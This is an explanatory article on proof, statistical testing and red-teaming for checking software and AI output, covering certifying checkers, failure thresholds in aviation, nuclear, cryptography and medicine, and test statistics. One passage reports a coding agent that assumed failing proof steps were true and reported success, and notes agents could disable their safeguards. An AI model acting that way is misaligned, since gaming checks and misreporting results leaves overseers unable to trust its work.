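# Formal proof compared with testing and red-teaming as ways to make AI outputs safe

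## What do proofs, tests and red-teaming each establish?

AI systems now write computer programs, mathematical proofs, plans and technical answers faster than people can read them. People can check this output in three broad ways. Formal verification means proving by logic that the output meets a precise requirement. Statistical testing means running it on a sample of inputs and estimating how often it fails. Red-teaming, named after military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy, means searching for ways to make it fail.

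Proofs, tests and red-teaming are all older than modern AI, and so is the argument over what each is worth. The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. This is true except when every possible input can be tested, which is feasible only for small problems.

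### Checking an output and checking the model behind it

Suppose an AI model writes a sorting program. One could check either the program or the model, meaning the trained neural network that wrote it and will write others. A proof about the program holds for every input the proof covers, but it is no evidence about the next program the model writes. A conclusion about the model is much harder to establish, because it would have to cover outputs that do not exist yet, in reply to requests nobody has thought of.

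An output can be trustworthy even when its producer is not. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers a and b. If a program returns only the answer g, the user has to trust it. A "certifying" program also returns a witness, here two integers s and t with g = s·a + t·b. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6 and the witness is s = −1 and t = 3, because −84 + 90 = 6. The user checks that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide −84 + 90, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. This argument holds even if the three numbers came from a buggy program, a liar or a language model.

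The check is also far simpler than the computation. For one graph algorithm in the software library LEDA, the description and code take up 15 pages, while the checker fits on one. Even so, when Alkassar and colleagues set out to prove that checker correct, they found that it left out a necessary condition. The programming language Go uses an extended version of the divisor algorithm to make RSA encryption keys. Arquint (2026), in *GCD*, found that Go's code for the algorithm departed from the proved version it was supposed to copy. It was not yet clear whether that code could give wrong results, but the key-making code checks each result before using it, so the worst outcome was an error message and no key.

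For the same reason, people can use proofs that an AI has written. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a language model's nonsense does no harm in a proof, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. In Philipp's (2026) *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, AI agents write every proof and every line of code, and no person reads them. Philipp's system also treats solvers, the programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, as untrusted. If a solver's answer is yes, it can produce a solution to check. If the answer is no (for instance, no attack on this network is possible), there is no solution to check, so the system requires a certificate, a step-by-step refutation that a small verified checker can follow.

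A rejection in such a scheme does not prove the answer wrong, since the witness alone may be bad. Such rejections waste some good outputs but let no bad ones through. An acceptance covers only the property checked, so a correct witness for a divisor is no evidence that the program left the user's files alone. The generator must also be unable to disable or bypass the checker. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that assumed failing proof steps were true, then reported success. Philipp's safeguards run under the same user account as the agents, and Philipp concedes that an agent could deliberately disable them.

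### A function with one bad input

A small program can show how the kinds of evidence differ. Computers commonly store whole numbers in 32 bits, which gives 4,294,967,296 possible values, from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The obvious function for absolute value returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. For the most negative input, the answer should be 2,147,483,648, which is one too large for the format. In wrap-around arithmetic, where numbers past the top of the range continue from the bottom, the function returns −2,147,483,648 instead. It is wrong on that one input and correct on all the others.

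Java's standard absolute-value function behaves this way. OpenJDK's proposal *add Math.absExact* calls the behaviour "surprising, but true" and adds a second function that stops with an error instead. A warning in the source code of the Chromium browser project describes a typical case, in which programmers apply the function to random integers to make them positive and, very rarely, one stays negative.

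### Proof

A proof starts from a specification, a precise statement, in a formal language, of what an output must do or must never do. For the absolute-value function it might be that the result is never negative and always equals x or −x. Formal verification then establishes a claim of this form:

*Given assumptions A, for every input x in the set D, the output f(x) meets the specification S.*

Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, says that a proof analyses the program without running it and is certain within the limits of the theory and the tools. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, describes an AI-written proof about a data-compression program as holding for every possible input, but the theorem on the slide covers only data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, about a gigabyte. The restriction is sensible, but it leaves larger files outside the set D, so a user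 with one has no guarantee.

Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, software that people or AI systems use to write specifications and proofs and that checks them mechanically. A small core called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof. De Moura gives the example of proving that 3 is odd, which requires a number k with 3 = 2k + 1. The kernel accepts a proof that uses k = 1 and rejects one that uses k = 2. Only the kernel has to be right about whether a proof is valid, however elaborate the program that searched for it. As in the divisor example, the proof is the witness and the kernel is the checker.

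The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold: the specification, the system model (a mathematical description of the language or machine on which the program runs), the kernel, the runtime and the hardware. If the output is a plan for a robot or a company, the system model has to be a world model, a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings. If an AI translated the requirement from ordinary into formal language (autoformalisation), somebody has to check that the translation kept the meaning. Even for a system designed to minimise what must be trusted, Philipp's published list of what remains trusted includes a kernel, compilers, the programs that read input files and human review of the specifications. A soundness bug is a fault in a proof checker that lets it accept a proof of something false.

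The absolute-value function shows how much a proof can depend on the system model. OpenJML, a verifier for Java programs, can treat integers in several ways. By default, it models the machine's arithmetic in the code and reports an error wherever a result might not fit. In this mode it cannot verify the function and reports an error at the line with the negation. If the programmer adds the assumption that the input is not the most negative integer, the proof succeeds, and the exception is written down where later users can see it. OpenJML also has a "math" mode, in which integers are unbounded. Every negative number then has a positive counterpart, so the function meets its specification on every input. That proof is logically valid, but it doesn't apply to the function as Java runs it, with bounded integers.

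Professionals have missed integer overflow, where a number is too large for the space the computer has allotted to it, in programs that had been proved correct. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a textbook search procedure whose author had both proved it correct and tested it. The procedure added two positions in a list to find the midpoint, and for lists of about a billion items the sum overflowed. The fault went unnoticed for two decades. *Automated Verification of Integer Overflow* (2019) reports that an overflow checker found 43 bugs in about 14,000 lines of programs that had already passed verification.

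A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one. When OpenJML reports that the prover "cannot establish" an assertion, the program may be wrong, or the prover may just not be powerful enough. Arquint discovered the two departures in Go's code through a failed proof attempt, after three code reviewers had missed them. Each broke the reasoning of the earlier proof, but Arquint then found a different proof, which showed that the code had always returned correct answers. So a failed proof shows people where to look, and in the absolute-value case they would find the bug there.

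### Statistical testing

A statistical test supports a claim with a different shape:

*With confidence c, an input drawn from the distribution Q makes the program fail with probability less than p.*

The distribution is meant to match the inputs that occur in use. The claim also depends on a test oracle, which decides whether a test result is right or wrong. The oracle can be a single comparison with zero for absolute value, but for a medical answer it may be a doctor or another AI model, each with its own error rate. Even for absolute value, a tester who compares the function's results with those of Java's built-in version will pass the bad input, because both give the same wrong answer.

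Suppose the oracle is sound and the tester draws a million integers at random, each value equally likely. The chance that the bad one is among them is about 1,000,000 divided by 4,294,967,296, or 0.02%. The tester would need roughly three billion tests for an even chance of finding it. After a million clean results, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million (a later section gives the formula). That is true, since the real rate is one in 4.3 billion, but it doesn't establish that the function always works. How much the difference matters depends on use. A service that takes the absolute value of a million random integers every second will process the bad one about every 72 minutes.

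Uniform random inputs may also differ from the inputs the function receives in use. If a program uses the most negative integer to mark a missing sensor reading, the function will fail each time a sensor drops out. The million passing tests don't bound the failure rate in that program, because their inputs came from a different distribution.

### Red-teaming

A red team's work can end in either of two claims:

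*Here is an input x on which the output violates the specification.*

*A search of this kind, with this much effort, found no such input.*

A failed test proves that a fault exists, and anyone can check the result by running the same input again. An experienced tester checking an absolute-value function would try the values where programmers usually make mistakes, which are 0, 1, −1, the largest integer and the smallest integer. The smallest integer exposes a fault that a million random tests would almost certainly miss.

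The second claim is harder to use because red-teamers choose inputs they expect to cause trouble, so a search that finds nothing does not give a failure rate. Its value depends on whether the searchers' ideas about where faults lie match the actual fault. If someone had planted a wrong answer at some unremarkable nine-digit number, the list of boundary values would have missed it.

Fuzzing automates part of the search for bad inputs by running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes or other violations. Many fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new parts of the code and vary them further. Fuzzing needs an oracle too. Java's absolute-value function returns a negative number on the bad input without crashing, so a fuzzer that watches only for crashes could try that exact input and miss the bug.

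### Methods in between

The exception to Dijkstra's maxim is exhaustive testing. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, one can try them all, and the result has the same "for every input" form as a proof. This is practical for 32-bit numbers. According to a note in the test code of the programming language Rust, running through every 32-bit floating-point number takes about an hour. Exhaustive testing also has an advantage over proof, since it runs the real code on the real machine and needs no system model. It would have caught the fault that the proof about unbounded integers missed. Rob Pike, writing on the Unix history mailing list TUHS (2024), considers it more valuable than fuzzing, though fuzzing reaches the troublesome cases sooner.

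The time needed to test every input grows rapidly with the size of the input. At Rust's pace, testing every 64-bit number would take about half a million years. In 1970, Dijkstra calculated that trying every pair of inputs on a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers would take more than 10,000 years, at some tens of microseconds per multiplication.

Property-based testing uses a formal specification, as proof does, but its evidence comes from running tests. The tester writes down a general property, such as "the result is never negative", and a tool generates inputs in search of a counterexample. Many such tools deliberately favour extreme values, so they tend to find bugs at those values quickly. If a tool finds no counterexample, any failure rate estimated from the tests applies to the tool's own mix of inputs, which is seldom the mix found in actual use.

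Bounded model checking comes closer to proof. The tool combines the program and the negation of its specification into one logical formula, covering all runs up to a fixed number of steps, and passes it to a solver. Any solution gives an input that makes the program violate its specification. If the solver proves there is none, the program is correct on every input within the bound, again assuming that the system model and the solver are right. The absolute-value function has no loops and finishes in a couple of steps, so the bound can cover every run, and a tool that models 32-bit arithmetic will find the failing input, −2,147,483,648. For a server that runs for months, finding no failure in the first 50 steps does not rule out one at step 51.

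## When is "mostly correct" not good enough?

Java's absolute-value function is wrong on one input, and people use it every day. Whether such a rare error matters depends on what the function is used for. Computer scientists disagree about how much software can tolerate such errors, and the question has become more pressing now that language models, which produce likely rather than certain answers, write so much software.

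### Meyer's argument

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, argues in an article on AI and software engineering (published in 2025 and revised in 2026) that professional software is close to all-or-nothing. A program that is only probably right doesn't meet the customer's requirements. He accepts that a statistically good answer is enough for some other tasks. A translation with one clumsy sentence is still useful, and so is an image classifier that occasionally mislabels a photo.

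Meyer sorts software into three classes by the consequences of failure. Acute systems can kill people or wreck a mission if they fail. Business systems run the operations of companies and governments, and their failures cost money. Casual programs are small programs written for a passing need, and their errors are a nuisance. The all-or-nothing claim is about professional software, so it applies to acute and business systems.

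In support, Meyer uses a calculation that goes back to Dijkstra. Suppose a program has N modules, each correct with probability p, and errors in different modules are independent. Then:

*Probability that every module is correct = p^N*

If each module has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that 1,000 modules are all correct is about 37%. For 5,000 modules, it is below 1%. For a 99% chance that all 1,000 are correct, each module would need a 99.999% chance of being correct.

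This calculation counts a module as incorrect if it fails on even one input, as the absolute-value function does. So the 63% of thousand-module programs that contain an incorrect module may include many that nobody ever sees fail. Showing that those programs are not good enough takes a further argument.

### Why a small error rate can be too high

There are several such arguments, and they apply to different systems.

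Errors compound when a result depends on many steps in a row. An AI agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 200-step plan without a mistake only about 13% of the time. The agent needs either much more reliable steps or a check after each one, so that it can fix an error before building on it.

"Mostly correct" is not good enough when a single failure does more harm than all the successes do good. An average error rate is a sensible measure for film recommendations, where good results can make up for bad ones, but a poor one when a failure kills people or destroys the only copy of something, because later successes can't undo the loss.

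An average failure rate also assumes that inputs arrive more or less at random, but an attacker chooses them deliberately. If the most negative 32-bit integer makes a bank's server pay out money, an attacker will send it repeatedly, even if the other 4,294,967,295 values are safe. Making failures rarer helps against an attacker only if it also makes them harder to find.

In mathematics, one wrong step can invalidate the whole result. An argument with one false step out of 1,000 doesn't prove its theorem, whereas a word processor with one broken module out of 1,000 may still work well enough. This problem is separate from compounding, which concerns how likely it is that there is an error somewhere.

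Lastly, heavy use makes rare errors frequent, as with the service that hits the absolute-value bug about every 72 minutes. In this case, lowering the error rate far enough does solve the problem.

### How well does the argument hold up?

In a reply to Meyer, Sepulveda-Jimenez agrees that AI generation should be combined with formal proof but rejects several of Meyer's premises, including that errors in different modules are independent. Programmers and language models make related mistakes in related places, so errors in different modules tend to occur together.

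When faults cluster, the whole program is more likely to be correct than the compounding calculation suggests. Suppose the 1,000 modules form 100 groups of ten, and in each group either all ten are correct or, with probability 0.1%, all ten are wrong. Each module is still correct with probability 99.9%, but the chance that the whole program is correct is now 0.999^100, or about 90%, instead of the 37% for independent faults. The average number of faulty modules is still one per program, but the faults are concentrated in fewer programs. Real defects also cluster, though less neatly than in this example. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) cites an analysis of a numerical library in which typically 80% of the components had no known defect.

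Correlated failures make redundancy, the usual engineering remedy for unreliable parts, less effective. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Language models make this approach easy to try because the second and third versions cost almost nothing.

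*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a well-known 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of human programmers. In the original, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-launch decision program, and the versions failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron and colleagues gave the same specification document to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an initial screen of 200 tests and were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed at once on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent.

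Voting still reduced failures. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on less than one of the million inputs. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. If most of the agents misread a requirement in the same way, voting will select that misreading.

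*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 224 contest-style programming problems, with twelve models and five programming languages. The study counted a program as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from the same model, that share was below 30%. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

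Redundancy is therefore useful where any drop in failures helps, and a two-thirds reduction is worthwhile for many business systems. But redundancy is weak support for a claim that failures almost never happen. It also does little when related models write both the specification and the program, since they may make the same mistake in each, and Sepulveda-Jimenez regards this as the real open problem.

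Sepulveda-Jimenez's other main objection is to the choice between "works" and "useless". A program can be correct on every input or only on nearly all the inputs that occur in use, and most business software is the second kind. That seems right, since companies run on programs with long lists of known bugs and customers keep paying for them. But being correct on nearly all the usual inputs is less reassuring when someone outside the company can choose the inputs.

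Some fields go further and introduce errors deliberately. In approximate computing, engineers build hardware and software that give slightly wrong results in return for speed or lower power use. *Approximate Computing Survey, Part I* (2023) lists image processing, machine learning, database search and financial analysis among its applications. The idea had a hostile reception at first. Martin Rinard, one of its pioneers, worked on keeping programs running through their own errors, and a reviewer called the idea "an abomination", according to yuxili, in *Does correctness still matter?*

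Errors matter less when people can detect them quickly and undo them. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the software security company Trail of Bits, lists this as one of the conditions in which language models work well. The program crashes or prints something obviously wrong, and the model tries again. In the essay's example of how this can go wrong, a developer asked Anthropic's Claude to fix a crash in a program that looks for copied code. Claude rewrote a working function, after which the program stopped crashing but no longer produced any output. Two file names that differed only in capital letters had caused the crash. Anyone who checked only for crashes would have accepted the repair, but the project's existing tests exposed the new error.

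Finding errors also takes time. *When AI Gets It Almost Right Lessons from AI Assisted Software Development* (2026), a keynote at the program comprehension conference ICPC, was about this problem. When a model does most of a task, someone still has to find and repair the part that is wrong, and may have to understand all of it to do so. An output that is 95% right can therefore save much less than 95% of the work.

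Whether "mostly correct" is good enough also depends on what the AI's output replaces. If people did the job before and made mistakes too, insisting on perfection could mean keeping the worse option. Trail of Bits' essay suggests that the error rate should ideally be lower than a human's, and its author thought that models such as Claude Opus 4.5 were nowhere near this. Models have improved a great deal since. But even an AI with a lower error rate can produce more errors in total. If a company's AI makes half as many errors per thousand lines as its programmers did and writes ten times as much code, the company will have five times as many errors. And if thousands of companies use the same model, they may all get the same error.

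Meyer writes that programs are only useful if they are "correct or very close to correct", which is less strict than the all-or-nothing slogan suggests. Somebody still has to decide how close is close enough, and the answer will differ between flight control software and invoicing software. In a keynote at FSE 2026, a software engineering conference, Carnegie Mellon University researcher Mary Shaw argued that engineers already settle for good enough but have no systematic way to choose which combination of methods gives enough confidence for the money. Most methods also compare the code with its specification, which leaves open whether the system suits its purpose.

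The compounding calculation does not show that professional software must be perfect. The case for near-perfection is strong where a failure is catastrophic or an attacker chooses the inputs, and much weaker where errors are visible and reversible. This distinction doesn't match Meyer's classes well. An online shop is a business system, but its password checks need to be nearly perfect even though its layout code can be mostly correct.

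### Civil aircraft

Several industries have had to put a number on "very close", and the best-known number comes from aviation. Under American rules, a failure that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable". Current guidance on what this means is in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), from the Federal Aviation Administration. The allowed probability falls as the consequences get worse:

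- a major failure, which could injure people or noticeably reduce safety margins: on the order of 10^-5 per flight hour or less
- a hazardous failure, which could kill or seriously injure a small number of people: 10^-7 or less
- a catastrophic failure: 10^-9, or one in a billion flight hours, or less

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that 10% of them resulted from faults in the design of aircraft systems. They concluded that such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. To check this directly, they would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results. Instead, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the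 risk:

*10^-6 × 10% ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour*

The figure of 100 was a convenient round number. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older European version of the guidance, describes it as "assumed, arbitrarily". The FAA keeps the figure because aircraft designed with it, along with other precautions, have proved acceptably safe.

With narrow exceptions, the FAA doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. It also generally considers a calculation alone to be insufficient evidence, because the inputs are uncertain. If experience shows that a failure can happen, the manufacturer can't use a calculated probability of 10^-9 to dismiss it.

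The 10^-9 figure sometimes quoted as the required reliability of aircraft software applies to failures of the aircraft's functions. Daniels and Tudor point out that DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, assigns no failure rate to software. Instead, developers follow stricter procedures when an error would have worse consequences. One reason for avoiding a number is that nobody could test for it, since demonstrating 10^-9 would take more than a billion failure-free hours (calculated in a later section).

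### Factories, nuclear plants and railways

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that protect people from industrial hazards, such as a system that shuts off a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels. For a system that acts only occasionally, the levels are based on the probability that it fails when needed. According to Daniels and Tudor, the range is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 at level 1, and between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at level 4. For a system that works continuously, level 4 means between 10^-9 and 10^-8 dangerous failures per hour.

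A level 1 system that fails one time in 20 is "mostly correct", and the standard permits it because the required level depends on how much risk the other protections leave. Suppose that pressure in a reactor would reach a deadly level once every five years without the shutdown system, and the company will tolerate one such accident in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which is level 3. If the reactor also has a mechanical relief valve that works nine times out of ten, independently of the electronics, the shutdown system may fail once in 200 demands, and level 2 is enough.

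The per-hour and per-demand figures are roughly the same requirement in different units. A year has 8,760 hours, so a system that faces one demand a year and fails on one demand in 100,000 allows about 10^-9 accidents per hour. The standard is in its second edition, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third.

Nuclear regulators are wary of claims that software has a very low failure rate. Guidance for British inspectors has treated one failure per 10,000 demands as the best rate that anyone can justifiably claim for a computer-based safety system with existing techniques. A plant's operator may not claim a lower rate, even if the system is in fact more reliable. An operator who needs better protection has to add a second system of a different kind.

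In a common position published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), regulators from several countries also agree that a safety assessment of software cannot consist only of verifying and testing the finished code. They want to know how its developers specified, designed and wrote it. This conflicts with the last section's principle that a good enough check makes the producer irrelevant. The regulators' caution is reasonable if the check covers only part of what matters, as most checks do.

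Railway signalling has similar limits. The European standard EN 50129 requires a signalling function at the highest integrity level to have a rate of dangerous failures below 10^-8 per hour. A 2015 EU regulation used 10^-9 per operating hour, the same figure as in aviation, for technical failures that could lead directly to a catastrophic accident. But a train can stop safely in a way that an aircraft in flight cannot, so engineers design signalling equipment to turn signals red when it detects something wrong. A system that often stops trains for no reason may be safe despite the delays, and the strict limit applies only to dangerous errors, such as showing green when there is a train ahead.

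### Cryptography and smart contracts

Cryptographers aim for far lower failure rates than most engineers do. ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2024, lets two computers agree on a secret key and should resist attack by quantum computers. Because it uses random noise, the two computers can end up with different keys. The standard gives the probability as between about 10^-42 and 10^-53, depending on the version. The rate is so low because an attacker who can provoke and observe enough disagreements can learn about the secret key. If disagreements were only an inconvenience, one in a million would be acceptable, since the computers could try again.

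No test could confirm a rate of 10^-42. The figure comes from a mathematical analysis of the method and doesn't account for bugs in a particular program that implements it.

A program that makes one error in a billion signatures can still give away its secret key. In the RSA system, a public key contains a number N, the product of two secret prime numbers p and q. To sign a message, represented by a number m, many programs do the calculation separately for p and for q, then combine the results into a signature s. Anyone can check the signature by raising s to a public power e and comparing the result with m. In the 1990s, cryptographers noticed that an error in only the calculation for q reveals p. The difference s^e − m is then divisible by p but not by q, so the greatest common divisor of s^e − m and N is p. Anyone with the message and the faulty signature can quickly compute p and use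 it to forge signatures.

Cryptographic code also has to meet requirements beyond giving the right answer. According to Trail of Bits' essay, such code must take the same time on every input, because an attacker can otherwise learn secrets from small differences in timing. A program could pass every test that compares outputs and still fail this requirement.

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. No regulator sets a failure rate for them. Their code is usually public and hard to change, anyone can send them inputs, and a successful attacker is paid immediately. In 2016, an attacker found that an investment fund called The DAO sent out a withdrawal before it updated the customer's balance. By repeatedly requesting a new withdrawal before the previous one finished, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth about $50 million. In 2017, a user of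 the Parity wallet took control of code that hundreds of other wallets shared, and deleted it, which made more than 500,000 ether in those wallets inaccessible.

Even "irreversible" losses can sometimes be reversed. After the DAO attack, most of the Ethereum network's operators agreed to change its records and return the money. They did not do the same for Parity's customers, and few contracts are large enough for anyone to consider it.

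### Processors

In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that his computer gave slightly wrong answers when dividing. The fault was in Intel's Pentium processor, whose division circuit relied on a table with five missing entries. For example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 should be 1.33382, but the chip gave 1.33374.

Intel estimated that the error affected one in nine billion random divisions, and that an ordinary spreadsheet user would meet it once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold computers with the chip but also made a rival one, estimated that a user could meet it as often as every 24 days. Its researchers argued that the numbers in real spreadsheets are not random and hit the gaps in the table far more often. This is the problem of the wrong input distribution again, and the two estimates differ by a factor of about 400,000.

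Even at Intel's figure of one error per user every 27,000 years, one of two million users would meet an error about every five days. None of them would know, because the wrong answer looks like any other number. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed accurate division. No official threshold required it to do more, but customers insisted that a processor should divide correctly. After a public outcry, Intel offered everyone a replacement and set aside $475 million for the cost.

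### Medicine

Some medical software is useful even with error rates that would be far too high for a processor. In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. In the trial behind the decision, it correctly identified about 87% of patients who had more than mild disease and about 90% of those who did not. Patients with a positive result see an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm, and those with a negative result are tested again in a year. Many people with diabetes had no regular eye examination, so the alternative was often no screening. Missed cases are still harmful, and the same error rate would be unacceptable if a positive result led straight to surgery.

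Mostly correct software is not good enough for a machine that delivers radiation or drugs. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. One of its software faults involved a counter that could hold only 256 values. The program added one to the counter on each pass through a setup routine, and checked the position of a component only if the counter was not zero. On every 256th pass the counter returned to zero and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the component out of place.

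Medical regulation reflects this range of uses. Under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, as amended in 2015, manufacturers classify software by the harm it could do and must assume that it will fail with a probability of 1. They can put dangerous software in a lower class by adding protection outside the software, such as a mechanical limit on the dose, but not by arguing that it rarely fails. There is no universal number like 10^-9 for the remaining risk, and manufacturers have to set and defend their own criteria for each device.

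### Mathematics

A mathematical proof is supposed to contain no errors, but mathematicians still make them. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in 1993, had a gap that took him and Richard Taylor about a year to repair. Other errors last longer. In 1998, Carlos Simpson published an argument that the main theorem of a paper by Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov was false. Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, did not accept this until 2013, and later cited such experiences as a reason for working on computer-checked proof.

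Mathematicians tolerate errors in published proofs because most are repairable, and because others reprove and reuse the important results until problems show up. That slow process works less well when AI systems produce long proofs faster than anyone can read them. OpenAI has already had to retract mathematics papers, as a later section discusses. An error rate of one proof in 100 might be acceptable to a reader who wants ideas to explore. But if a new theorem depends on 100 of those proofs and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is about 37%. Dijkstra's compounding calculation therefore applies here almost unchanged.

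| Domain | Threshold or rule | Where it comes from | Main reason small error rates matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft | Catastrophic failure on the order of 10^-9 per flight hour or less, and never from a single failure | Concorde's accident target, divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions | One failure is catastrophic |
| Industrial protection | From 1 failure in 10 demands down to 1 in 100,000, by integrity level | The risk left over by other protections | One failure is catastrophic |
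| Nuclear protection | Claims no better than 10^-4 per demand for one computer-based system (British guidance) | Regulators' judgement of what evidence can support | One failure is catastrophic |
| Railway signalling | Dangerous failures below 10^-8 per hour at the highest level | European standards and regulation | One failure is catastrophic |
| Cryptography | ML-KEM key disagreement between about 10^-42 and 10^-53 | Mathematical analysis of the method | An attacker chooses the input |
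| Smart contracts | No official figure | Losses in past attacks | An attacker chooses the input, and losses are hard to reverse |
| Processors | No official figure | Customers' expectations | Rare errors happen daily across millions of machines |
| Medical screening | Accuracy set for each device | Clinical trials and comparison with existing care | Often tolerable, if someone follows up the result |
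| Treatment machines | Assume that the software will fail | IEC 62304 | One failure is catastrophic |
| Mathematics | No errors in principle | The definition of a proof | One wrong step voids the result, and later results build on it |

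## How much reliability can testing demonstrate?

The thresholds in the last section range from one failure in ten demands to one in a billion hours. A short calculation shows which of these thresholds a tester could confirm by running the system and counting failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent of each other. The probability that it passes all of n tests is then:

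*(1 − p)^n*

A tester who has seen n passes and no failures wants to rule out high values of p. The usual method is to reject any value that would have made such a clean run unlikely, meaning that its probability would have been α or less. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05. Setting (1 − p)^n to be at most α and solving for n gives, for small p:

*n ≥ ln(1/α) / p*

The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so at 95% confidence the tester needs about 3/p tests without a failure. Equivalently, n clean tests put the failure rate below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. This is where the bound of three in a million for the absolute-value function came from. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the resulting numbers for the integrity levels of IEC 61508, and the same formula extends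 them to aviation's target:

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 demands | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 460 million hours |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

"95% confidence" here means that a system with a failure rate of 3/n or worse would pass the whole test at most one time in 20. A team that fails the test and tries again gets another chance to pass by luck, so the number of attempts matters too.

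### One failure in a billion hours

Three billion hours is about 340,000 years. Even running 1,000 copies of the system at once, a manufacturer would need about 340 years of testing without a failure.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a target ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and they noted that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems.

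Running the software faster than real time helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs every second, so there is far more to simulate. To meet the target in their example, it would have to fail on no more than about three inputs in 10^15.

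Computers have become much faster since 1993. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reports that tests of a control algorithm at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory could run at about a million per second on each processor core. At that speed, 1,000 cores could test 10^15 inputs in under two weeks. But when a test oracle also checked each answer, the speed fell to 320 per second per core, and the same number of tests would take about a century.

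Even with a fast oracle, the inputs would have to come from a simulator. Suppose a certain combination of icing and sensor failure occurs once in ten million flight hours, and the simulator's designers never thought of it. No amount of simulated flying will show how the software handles it. The calculation also treats successive inputs as unrelated, although an aircraft's position and speed depend on what they were a moment earlier.

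### The odds of another clean run

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), using Bayesian statistics. In this approach, a person starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results arrive. Suppose someone knows nothing about a system and considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the probability that the next m tests will also pass is:

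*(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)*

When m equals n, this is just over one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has only about an even chance of getting through a second year without a failure. To be 99% sure of a failure-free year, the user would first need about 99 failure-free years.

The even odds depend on the starting belief. An engineer who knows that a careful team wrote the program, or who has a proof of part of it, can reasonably start with more confidence. But feasible amounts of testing add so little confidence in a failure rate as low as 10^-9 that anyone who claims such a rate is getting nearly all of their confidence from evidence they had before the tests.

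### What happens after a failure

Real systems fail tests, and engineers then fix them. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, worked out how much more testing a repaired system needs. The question came up when a power company offered to show that a nuclear reactor's software-based shutdown system would fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000. The plan was to simulate 5,000 situations requiring a shutdown, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence, and the system had to handle every one correctly.

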